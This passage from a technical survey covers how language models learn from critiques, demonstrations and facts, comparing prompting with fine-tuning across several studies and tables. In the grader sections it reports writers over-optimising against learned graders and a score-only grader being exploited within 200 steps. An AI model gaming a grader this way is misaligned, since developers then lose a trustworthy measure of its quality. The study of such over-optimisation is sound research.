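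Their formula also covers a version of imitation learning from language feedback, in which correct second answers have a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so the model imitates only the successful refinements. This worked less well, probably because the model learned nothing from its failures.

#### Learning to predict the critique

The other method trains the model to write the critique itself, given the request and its own answer. The training objective becomes

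total reward − λ × (−log P(critique | request, answer))

where λ sets how much the prediction of critiques counts. It isn't obvious that learning to criticise an answer should lead to better answers. Song and colleagues' explanation starts from how little a model learns from rewards while it is still failing. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to estimate reliably how even one aspect of its weights should change. Every failed attempt, however, comes with a critique, and each token of the critique gives the model something to learn.

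They support this by proving that, in a simplified model that learns from a fixed set of attempts, predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rewards alone would barely affect. The proof doesn't establish that these changes lead to higher rewards, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

#### What the critiques added

The table shows results for first attempts, with no critique in the prompt. The first four rows are percentages of problems solved, and the last two are scores out of 10.

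| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
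| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Binary Matrix, in which the model has to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, is an exception to the general pattern because plain training on two attempts was enough to improve the first attempt. On the other two puzzles, both new methods succeeded more than twice as often as GRPO.

The gains in mathematics were much smaller. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, whereas MATH-500 differs from the model's training problems. On the 2024 AIME problems, no method scored above 9%. For WritingBench, Song and colleagues used the model they had trained on LitBench stories, so the improvement suggests that some of the training carried over to other kinds of writing. However, language models judged both writing tasks, and their preferences may differ from those of human readers.

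To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a single sentence saying whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500. This is good evidence that the critiques helped by providing more than a verdict on the answer.

Critiques can help on tasks like Shortest Path, where the model has to find a route through a maze or answer "infeasible" if there isn't one. When trained with GRPO on single attempts, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" every time. Its success rate stopped at 38.5%, perhaps because about that share of the mazes had no route. A reward of 0 showed only that this answer was wrong, but a critique could point out a move the model had overlooked.

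Some critiques supplied the solution as well as pointing out a mistake. In published examples, a maze critique lists every square on the route to the goal, and a mathematics critique gives the correct sum. The critic also had nearly 30 times as many parameters as the model it was teaching, so part of the gain may have come from passing on a stronger model's solutions. Song and colleagues didn't measure how much by comparing their methods with fine-tuning on Qwen's own solutions. By contrast, a user who writes "leave out the excuses" gives a direction without supplying the finished note. Song and colleagues caution that real feedback can be noisy or subjective and would probably need filtering.

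A model trained to predict critiques can also critique its own drafts at answering time, without help from Qwen. On Knights and Knaves and MATH-500, revising with these critiques raised accuracy, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds. In mathematics, training the model's self-critiques with rewards alone made little difference, and also training it to predict the external critic's comments helped more.

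### Training models to use feedback in their prompts

Song and colleagues' methods train the model to manage without feedback. Other researchers keep feedback in the prompt and train the model to make better use of it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a feedback-conditional policy, a model that writes an answer to match a given comment. The idea comes from a way of looking at reinforcement learning as a search for answers that are likely to receive good feedback. By Bayes' rule,

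P(answer | request, feedback) ∝ P(answer | request) × P(feedback | request, answer)

An answer is likely under this formula if the model would plausibly write it and it would plausibly receive that feedback. The feedback can be any comment, rather than the high score used in ordinary reinforcement learning, so nobody has to turn the comment into a number.

For the long invitation note, the training text would contain the request, the comment "far too long, and it apologises four times", and then the note. The model can learn from a bad answer without learning to give it by default, because an unfavourable comment comes before the answer. Chain of Hindsight uses the labels "Good" and "Bad" on the same principle, but a comment can describe much more than a label. To get a better note, a user could put a favourable comment such as "brief and warm" in the prompt.

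The researchers hope that models can combine qualities described in different comments. They compare this to image generators, which learn from varied captions and can draw combinations that no caption described. A model might learn brevity from "brief but cold" and warmth from "warm but rambling", then write a brief, warm note. Training begins with existing answers and comments, and continues with answers the model writes as it learns.

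This approach makes models more responsive to feedback, including bad feedback. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. This may be harmless for matters of taste, such as the length of a note, because the user decides what is right. The risk is greater for facts, where a mistaken critique could lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

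*Tuning Less, Prompting More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar combination of training and prompting with examples, for translation and for rewriting text in a different style. Software retrieves examples for each request and places them in the prompt, and a small model learns in training to use them and to infer what the user prefers. On both tasks, this did better than fine-tuning on demonstrations, DPO and a related method called contrastive preference optimisation. The method changes the training and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A developer could adapt the model to a new user by changing the examples, with no further training.

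## The same feedback used by prompting and by fine-tuning

A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning would use the same feedback, task and model for both, but few studies do this. According to *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier comparisons used models of different sizes and sometimes different datasets, and some models may have seen the test material before. The studies that come closest to a fair comparison cover critiques, demonstrations and plain facts, and the better method isn't the same for all three.

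### Critiques for a grader

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training, which can mean 100,000 answers or more, too many for a human expert to read. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) therefore have a weaker model do most of the grading and use the expert's critiques to improve this grader. They compared putting the expert's feedback in the grader's prompt with fine-tuning the grader on it.

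In both arms, reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model that writes the answers. The arms differ only in how the grader learns, so comparing them doesn't show whether a prompted writer can match a trained one. A smaller test, described below, addresses that question.

In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories on a given topic. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, read proposals for AI safety research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The grader in each task was based on the same model as the writer. A stronger model took the place of the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 used for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The expert model wrote a detailed critique of each answer it assessed and scored it out of 100.

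Ye and Benton first trained each writer directly on the expert's own scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. They measured every other method by the share of this gain that it achieved, which they call the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = points gained with the method / points gained by direct training on the expert's scores

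On stories, recovering 35% of the gap means a gain of about 14 points, and recovering 80% means about 31. The 100% mark isn't a hard limit, because it depends on where Ye and Benton chose to stop the direct training. They stopped when the writer's answers began to lose variety.

| Task | Grader | Gap recovered | Points gained | Expert judgments, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
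| Stories | Unaided | 8% | 3 | Only to decide when to stop |
| Stories | With rubrics in its prompt | Up to 35% | 14 | 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, less data | About 80% | 31 | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, more data | 100% | 39 | 3 times fewer |
| Plans | Unaided | 39% | 7 | Only to decide when to stop |
| Plans | With rubrics in its prompt | About 35% | 6 | 30 times fewer |
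| Plans | Fine-tuned | 100% | 18 | 10 times fewer |

Prompting the grader saved experts the most time but achieved only about a third of the possible gain. On plans, the unaided grader did slightly better than the prompted one. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading guidance. Fine-tuning the grader achieved the full gain on both tasks.

#### Why the prompted grader stopped improving

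The method with rubrics works in rounds:

1. The expert assesses a fresh set of the writer's answers.
2. The expert model writes several rubrics (20 for stories, 10 for plans), each based on ten assessed answers.
3. Software tests each rubric on hundreds of other answers that the expert has scored, and keeps the three that bring the grader closest to the expert.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the writer for 50 steps, using the average of several grades for each answer.
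5. The expert scores 100 new answers. If the scores have fallen noticeably, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise it returns to step 4.

For stories, this took about 3,000 expert judgments. Most went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, and only a small share into writing the rubrics. A developer who counted only the ten assessments behind a rubric would badly underestimate how many judgments are needed.

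Once the writer had trained against the first rubrics, new ones added little and generally couldn't bring the grader as close to the expert as it had been at the start. Over-optimisation was also hard to undo, which is why Ye and Benton used so many judgments to catch it early.

They also put five of the expert's complete assessments in the prompt as examples, instead of a rubric. With some of these prompts, the grader agreed well with the expert at first, but the writer over-optimised against them sooner than against rubrics. Using separate examples for each story topic worked better, recovering about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 expert judgments, but the same approach failed on plans. Asking the expert about answers where the grader was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing answers at random.

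#### What more data did for the fine-tuned grader

In the fine-tuning arm, the grader learned to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the critique and the score. For stories, the smallest version began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000.

Fine-tuning on too few assessments lowered the grader's agreement with the expert below that of the unaided grader. Agreement recovered only with more examples and repeated passes over them. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a first batch in the thousands. A developer with a few dozen critiques would probably do better to put them in a prompt.

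The two arms also used different amounts of feedback. Each rubric distilled ten assessments, while the fine-tuned grader learned from thousands. Part of the fine-tuned grader's advantage may therefore come from being able to use more feedback, and the experiment doesn't show whether prompting or fine-tuning makes better use of the same ten assessments.

Fresh feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton trained new writers from scratch, each with a grader from a different stage. The graders from the second and third rounds led to full recovery, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained writer's stories, did not. It is therefore better to spread an expert's time across training than to use it all at the start.

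### Critiques without scores, and scores without critiques

In a further variant, Ye and Benton used context distillation. They included the expert's critique of a story in the prompt when the grader assessed it, then fine-tuned the grader to produce such assessments without the critique. Whether or not the prompt also included the expert's score, the method recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as ordinary fine-tuning did with the same number of stories. An expert who finds it hard to score a story could therefore just write down what is good and bad about it.

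In the other variant, the grader learned only the scores. It received as many examples as the largest fine-tuned version, which had recovered the whole gap, but the writer still over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon fell again.

This is strong evidence that a score alone is less useful than a score with a critique, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the critique's content. The graders trained on critiques wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the score-only grader gave a score immediately. The extra reasoning may have made the critique-trained graders harder to exploit.

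Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found a similar advantage when training a model to solve problems. They trained it with a right-or-wrong reward, a correct reference solution, or a step-by-step critique of the model's own reasoning. The critiques beat the reward by 16.11 percentage points and the reference solution by 5.27. The comparison with the reference solution is more informative because it and the critiques used the same training method. It suggests that a critique of the model's own attempt can teach more than a demonstration. Kara and Ersoy also found that the critiques mainly affected the tokens where the reasoning went wrong.

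Both studies used AI models as critics. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, but human experts would probably disagree with themselves and each other in less predictable ways. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, so small differences in their results mean little, though the gap between 35% and 100% is too large for chance to explain easily.

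### Critiques in the writer's own prompt

To test prompting alone, Ye and Benton left the writer's weights unchanged and used GEPA, which rewrites a prompt based on critiques of the answers. With budgets of hundreds to thousands of expert judgments, GEPA recovered none of the gap on stories and 25% of the gap on plans, where the gain was about 4.5 points. They take this to suggest that getting the most out of a model requires changing its weights.

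GEPA had beaten reinforcement learning on several tasks with checkable answers, so the result needs explaining. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer a partial explanation. A search for a better prompt has to tell good prompts from bad ones by scoring a sample of answers, and the differences between the measured scores have two sources:

variance in measured scores = variance from the sampled answers + variance from real differences between prompts

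The first term is noise. Suppose a search tests each prompt on 30 problems, with two answers per problem. The standard error of a success rate measured from these 60 right-or-wrong results can be as high as 6.5 percentage points, so a prompt that is actually two points better than another will often score lower.

Gao and colleagues measured both terms for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On IFBench, the instruction-following test, the real differences between prompts were larger than the noise. On AIME mathematics problems, the noise was larger. GEPA accordingly improved results on IFBench but not on AIME. (Agrawal and colleagues had found a modest gain on AIME with a different Qwen model.)

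Adding more problems reduces the noise, but it can also shrink the real differences between prompts. A prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another, so over a large and varied set all prompts begin to look equally good. This happened on AIME, whereas on IFBench a prompt that helped with one request tended to help with others. When Gao and colleagues searched with just two AIME problems on which the choice of prompt made a large difference, they found a prompt that also helped on other reasoning tests and did better than GEPA's.

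Story writing may resemble AIME in this respect. A reminder to check every formatting rule helps with almost any request that has them, but a story about a lighthouse and a story about a divorce may need different advice. The scores are also noisy, and a search has to divide a limited number of them among many candidate prompts.

A small model may also fail to follow good advice. The expert in the story task disliked clichés and explicit philosophical musings. An instruction to avoid both is easy to write, but Qwen3-8B may not recognise its own clichés. GEPA could have helped Haiku 4.5 on plans because Haiku is more capable. Nobody has tested these explanations on the two tasks.

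Ye and Benton tried only one method of searching for prompts. A different search or a stronger model might still improve stories by changing only the prompt.

### Moving the same feedback from the prompt into the weights

A more direct comparison uses one model in two states: untrained with feedback in its prompt, and trained on the feedback with nothing added to its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this possible for programming. In its method, the model attempts a problem and software runs the code. The same model then sees the error messages and, if one of its other attempts succeeded, that solution too. Training compares the probability of each token in the original attempt with and without this feedback:

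push on a token = log P(token, with the feedback in the prompt) − log P(token, without it)

If the feedback makes a token less probable, training makes the model less likely to generate that token in future. ICDPO uses the same subtraction to choose among whole drafts, whereas this training method uses it to change the model's weights.

Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of 131 programming problems. With the feedback in its prompt, the untrained model solved 42.5%. After training, it solved 48.3% with no feedback in its prompt. Training can therefore do more than preserve the effect of a prompt, because the model that reads the feedback also improves during training. However, the model had practised on these same problems, with half of the tests held back for the final evaluation, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new problems.

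The method depends on how well a model uses feedback in its prompt, because a model that can't make sense of an error message there can't teach itself from it. Large Qwen models gained much more from the method than from GRPO, which learns from scores alone. Small ones gained little, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did worse.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies the idea to ordinary conversations. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." Normally that complaint would affect only the rest of the conversation, but here it is also used to train the model not to add the unnecessary words.

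Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B were trained on 14,000 real conversations in which nobody had rated or compared the answers. Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult programming and mathematics requests fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

The side effects of fine-tuning depended on what the feedback was about. Both studies trained Qwen3-8B and tested its creative writing on the same benchmark, where it scored 13.7 before training. Training on programming feedback lowered the score to 11.1, while training on users' conversations raised it to 16.2. A prompt about programming could have been left out when the user wanted a story, but the trained weights affect both programming and story writing.

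### Demonstrations in the prompt and in training

Researchers have tested prompting against fine-tuning for longer with demonstrations than with comparisons or critiques. Most of the work with demonstrations used base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as chatbots. A base model may therefore respond to a question by listing more questions.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first looked at how much that further training changes. They compared answers by the chat version of Llama 2, token by token, with what the base model would have written at the same point. The base model ranked the chat model's token first in 77.7% of cases and in the top three in 92.2%. The differences were mostly stylistic, such as openings, transitions and safety warnings.

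If chat training mainly changes style, a few examples in the right style might replace it. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens that contains general rules and three example answers. GPT models scored the results from 1 to 5. The base version of Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. The largest Llama 2 also scored higher with URIAL (4.74) than as a chat model (4.67), but the smallest scored lower (4.33 compared with 4.47). Lin and colleagues thought that programming, mathematics and agents might still need fine-tuning.

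For each request, *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) automatically retrieved the most similar demonstrations from a collection of 9,716 and put them in the prompt, about nine on average. With these examples, the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 beat an older OpenAI model 78.4% of the time, up from 11.4% without them. Guanaco, a model of the same size fine-tuned on about 9,000 demonstrations, beat the OpenAI model 76.9% of the time.

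The nine demonstrations were selected by searching the whole collection, so the result does not show that nine demonstrations can replace 9,000. Random demonstrations, about 11 on average, gave a win rate of only 62.9%. Guanaco was also at a disadvantage because it was built on the first version of Llama, a weaker base model. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 had a win rate of 84.1%.

#### Equal numbers of demonstrations

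In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the URIAL experiments on MT-Bench, which scores answers to a request and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10. URIAL usually trailed the official chat models, often by a wide margin. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.13 with URIAL, while its chat version averaged 8.00. Some of URIAL's apparent success also came from a setting that makes the model always pick its most probable token. With that setting, a base Mistral model scored 6.61 on the first request without examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

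The official chat models had learned from far more than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a controlled test that gave prompting and fine-tuning the same number of demonstrations from the same collection. With Mistral, the two methods were almost equal on the first request up to about 50 demonstrations. Beyond that, fine-tuning kept improving, while prompting had levelled off after 10 to 30. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 demonstrations, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best result.

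The results were different for follow-up requests. Fine-tuning improved the answers even though the demonstrations contained no follow-ups. Adding demonstrations to the prompt made the answers worse, eventually worse than the base model's answers with no examples. The model seemed to copy the form of a single question and answer. Extending URIAL's three examples to two-part conversations raised Llama's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, so a developer can partly fix this weakness by choosing examples that resemble the real conversations.

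The prompted model seems to have learned mostly style. Mistral scored 6.94 on the first request when the prompt included URIAL's three answers without the questions, almost the same as with complete examples (6.99). Prompting may level off so early because a few answers are enough to convey a style, and more add little.

*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found that prompted base models lagged behind fine-tuned ones in longer conversations and in following precise instructions. They did better than the fine-tuned models at using tools and answering factual questions. On one set of factual questions, prompting with URIAL lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score from 36.3 to 30.2, while chat training lowered it to 21.8. The choice of prompt matters here too, since a prompt that had worked better on general requests lowered the smallest Llama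 2's score from 27.5 to 17.8.

Current models are already trained extensively for chat, so few people now need a prompt like URIAL. The controlled test is still useful because it holds the data constant. It suggests that prompting is the better first step with a few dozen demonstrations, and that fine-tuning works better with thousands or when the model must handle situations the demonstrations don't cover.

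### Facts in the prompt and in training

The opposite pattern appears when a model has to draw conclusions from new facts. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares putting a dataset of invented information in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt, in full or as a large sample, with fine-tuning the model on the same dataset.

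One dataset described fictional celebrities. A sentence might say that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", and the test would ask who directed that film. The model was almost always right when the dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. It had learned to recall the film from the name but not the name from the film, and it chose other names that had appeared as answers in training.

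Another test required combining two statements, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning led to some correct conclusions, but prompting led to many more. Prompting had less of an advantage on a larger dataset about 110 invented categories of animals and objects. Fine-tuning could handle some reversed facts there, probably because related facts supported the same conclusion. When the only information given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, prompting helped very little.

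Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve the fine-tuning data. They gave a model the facts in its prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the data. This closed the gap, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one. The original data already contained the information, but fine-tuning worked better once the text stated it explicitly.

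Most of the study's datasets used made-up words, which can cause a model to make mistakes, and all the results come from one old Gemini model. But other researchers have seen the same failure to reverse facts in several fine-tuned models, so it isn't unique to Gemini.

Preferences probably behave differently from facts. To answer the question about the film, the model has to retrieve one particular link and use it backwards. A preference for short notes applies to every note and doesn't have to be reversed. The style changes in Lin and colleagues' analysis suggest that fine-tuning is good at making a kind of answer more or less likely. In Zhao and colleagues' test, its effects also carried over to follow-up requests.

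Some critiques, however, contain facts or rules. To follow "Use first names, except with clients", a model must work out who is a client and apply the exception. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a model would do this better with the critique in its prompt than after fine-tuning on the critique's wording. A developer who wants the rule in the weights could have the prompted model write notes to many different people, then train on those notes. This is a form of context distillation, and it makes the critique's consequences explicit, as the added conclusions do for the facts.

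### Cost, persistence and undoing

According to Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuning requires training that permanently changes the weights, while prompting requires a longer prompt on every request. How much longer the prompt is depends on the feedback. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's instructions were up to 9.2 times shorter than the prompts of a competing method that includes demonstrations. If the added text is always the same, as with URIAL, the software can process it once and store the result. It can't do this when it picks new examples for each request, as Han's method does.

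A prompt is easier to change than fine-tuned weights, and different users of the same model can have different prompts at the same time. A developer can also reuse a prompt with another model. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six tasks by 9 points, compared with about 12 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini. Fine-tuned weights can't be transferred this way, though a developer can reuse the feedback to train the next model.

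*Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often weakens a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which can make feedback that users add later less effective. Prompting also has limits on hard problems. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 still failed many reasoning tasks after several rounds of comments from a teacher.

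The table's figures for expert judgments and for the gap recovered come from Ye and Benton's experiments. The fine-tuning totals are estimates based on the prompted grader using 3,000 judgments, 50 times fewer than direct training.

| | Feedback in the writer's prompt | Feedback in a grader's prompt, then training of the writer | Grader fine-tuned on feedback, then training of the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
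| Samples needed | A few demonstrations or critiques can change the answers; in Zhao and colleagues' test, gains levelled off after 10 to 30 demonstrations | About 3,000 expert judgments for stories | About 7,500 expert judgments for 80% of the gap on stories, and about 50,000 for all of it |
| Ceiling (gap recovered) | Stories 0%, plans 25%, using GEPA | About 35% on both tasks | 100% on both tasks |
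| Cost per request | Extra text to process each time, less if the software can store it | No extra text | No extra text |
| Persistence | Only while the text is in the prompt | In every conversation with the trained version | In every conversation with the trained version |
| Reversibility | Edit or delete the text | Go back to the earlier weights or train again | Go back to the earlier weights or train again |

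## Tests of whether models read a preference correctly

Researchers can test whether a model reads a preference correctly by changing the feedback, or the situation it applies to, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it should.

### Swapping the labels

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on personalised reward models, which score answers for one user instead of for people in general. They put four of the user's past preference pairs in the prompt and fine-tuned the models to predict from these pairs which of two new answers the user would choose.

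The users are simulated. The simplest dataset, UF-P-2, has two types of user, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds two more types, and a third dataset, PersonalLLM, builds each user from a different mix of ten reward models.

In one test, researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some pairs without changing the answers. They kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the new labels would choose the other of the two new answers. A model that read the pairs correctly would therefore always change its prediction. On average, the models changed only 14.05% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap.

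The models did use the pairs. On UF-P-2, a small Qwen model got 97.06% of its training examples right with the pairs in its prompt and 48.44% without them. But on new requests it got only 53.33% right, when guessing would get 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

That would explain the gap between training and testing. The software drew each example's four pairs from a pool of 100, which allows nearly four million combinations, so almost every training example had its own set. The model could recognise the set and memorise the answer that went with it, without reading the labels. It would have no memorised answer for a new request. If this is right, many of the initially correct predictions on UF-P-2 were lucky guesses, and the model had learned little about the user that a swap could reverse.

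An instruction to pay attention to the labels didn't fix the problem, even when the training prompts included it. The share of changed predictions rose from 6.83% to 8.98% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.82% to 8.17% on UF-P-4.

### Writing the pairs into temporary weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), falls between prompting and fine-tuning. It changes some of the model's weights, but only temporarily and for one user.

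In a transformer, the feed-forward network in each layer ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix, W. P-TTT adjusts this matrix in every sixth layer. The model reads the two answers in a pair separately, and the software takes the list of numbers that is about to meet W at the last token of each answer. If k⁺ is the list for the chosen answer and k⁻ the list for the rejected one, the update is

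new W = old W + step size × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where v is a list of numbers derived from the part of the model that produces the score. The update is one gradient step on a loss that falls as W moves the chosen answer towards a high score and the rejected answer towards a low one. The software can calculate it directly while the model reads, without the usual backward pass through the network.

The effect on a new answer depends on how much its own list, k, resembles those of the chosen and rejected answers. In a simplified version with one layer and a v of length 1,

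change in score = step size × (k⁺ − k⁻) · k

Suppose k has two numbers, for brevity and warmth. The short invitation note is (0.9, 0.4) and the long one is (0.1, 0.6), so the difference is (0.8, −0.2). With a step size of 0.5, a new brief note at (0.8, 0.5) gains 0.27 points and a rambling one at (0.2, 0.7) gains 0.01, so the brief note gains 0.26 points relative to the rambling one. If the labels are swapped, it loses 0.26 points relative to the rambling one.

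Wang and colleagues prove that in this one-layer setting, swapping all the labels exactly reverses the pairs' effect, though the prediction can stay the same. If the model favoured the brief note by 0.4 before reading any pairs, the note would lead by 0.66 with the original labels and still lead by 0.14 with the swapped ones. In the experiments, P-TTT changed 77.81% of the initially correct predictions after a swap.

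It also predicted users' choices better. These are the percentages of new choices that the Qwen model got right:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 49.88 | 58.35 | 48.83 |
| Pairs in the prompt | 53.33 | 60.46 | 51.05 |
| MRM (fine-tunes a few weights for each user) | 69.55 | 59.40 | 58.23 |
| P-TTT | 75.40 | 64.00 | 61.27 |

P-TTT's largest gain over the best competing method was 5.85 points, on UF-P-2, where it beat putting the pairs in the prompt by 22 points. Changing the weights wasn't enough by itself, since accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.12% when Wang and colleagues replaced the loss with one for predicting the next token. Keeping the pairs in the prompt as well as training on them made almost no difference (75.84%).

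These results are weak evidence about prompting a chat model. The reward models had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and their training may have rewarded memorising. A chat model given the same pairs hasn't had that training, so it can't rely on memorised answers, but it also hasn't practised using pairs.

Predicting a choice is also a different task from writing an answer. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy produced almost equally good text. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples in the prompt worked better than every method that used a reward model to guide the writing.

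### Changing the feedback given to general models

*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* comes closer to testing chat models. It gave models the same request with different feedback histories, so that any of the candidate answers could be the preferred one. Off-the-shelf models struggled to use the history, both when scoring answers and when writing them. Fine-tuning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use such histories helped, and the paper calls this step "almost necessary".

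Another version of the test swaps in a different person's examples instead of swapping the labels. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 annotators and asked four general models to predict each person's verdict on new pairs of answers, with "neutral" as a third option. Examples from the same person helped much more than examples from somebody else, so the models picked up something about the individual.

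The annotators had also explained their choices aloud while watching a replay of their work. The table gives the average share of verdicts that the models predicted correctly.

| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The person's choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| The person's choices and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

On helpfulness, the choices alone added half a point, and the reasons added another 3.6 points. Alazraki and colleagues found that removing critiques improved results in mathematics, so the gain from the reasons here is some evidence that critiques are more useful for matters of taste. But the gains were small, and overall the models did no better than a rule that always predicts a person's most common verdict.

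Older, simpler label-reversal tests use classification. The prompt might label positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", and the model has to continue the reversed pattern. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that large models did better than guessing on reversed labels, but their accuracy levelled off well below that on normal labels, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold. Swapping the labels made little difference when they were just "A" and "B". This suggests that the models could learn a new pattern from the prompt but had trouble overriding the labels' usual meanings.

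Model size only partly explains whether a model can learn reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that models as large as GPT-3 could eventually adopt them while smaller ones could not. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters learned them on some tasks, such as labelling hate speech. By analogy, a chat model should learn more easily that a user likes short notes than that a user likes rude ones, because chat training makes rudeness unlikely.

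A model can also react to labels without learning what they mean. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They changed only how many of the four examples in the prompt had the verdict "yes". On one dataset, people accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted 58.0% with one "yes" example, about 55% with two, and 86.0% with three. With three, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

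The set with three acceptances also had a different mix of questions, which may explain some of the jump. But a smaller test with a single example showed an effect in the same direction. Preference pairs avoid the problem because each has one chosen and one rejected answer, so swapping them doesn't change the balance between chosen and rejected answers.

Testing a cue in only one direction can also mislead. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with cues, such as a user's preference or a few examples, that favoured first one option and then the other. In 44% of the cases where a model had seemed neutral, it was significantly easier to push towards one option than the other. Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect.

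When a prompt conflicts with a preference trained into the weights, the model often still follows the trained preference. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), an opposing prompt reversed the direction of the trained shift in only 36 of 138 results. In one of these tests, a Llama model chose one label 84% of the time before training and 93% after. The opposing prompt lowered the rate to 66% in the untrained model, but only to 89% in the trained one. A developer who trains in one group's preferences may therefore make it harder for other users to get the opposite by prompting.

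### Keeping feedback within its scope

A model can get the direction of a preference right and still apply it too widely. A user who wants short notes for declining invitations may not want short condolence letters. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) developed C3PO, a fine-tuning method that starts from one sentence of feedback and trains the model to follow it where it applies and keep its other answers unchanged.

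One piece of feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with code only and no explanation. GPT-4 first lists categories of request where the feedback might matter. It then writes some requests to which the feedback applies and others that look related but should be answered as before. Unrelated requests come from an existing dataset.

| Type of request | Example | What the model should learn |
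|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a basic queue in Python | Prefer the revised answer to the original |
| Near scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for language processing? | Keep answering as before |
| Out of scope | When did the Haitian Revolution begin? | Keep answering as before |

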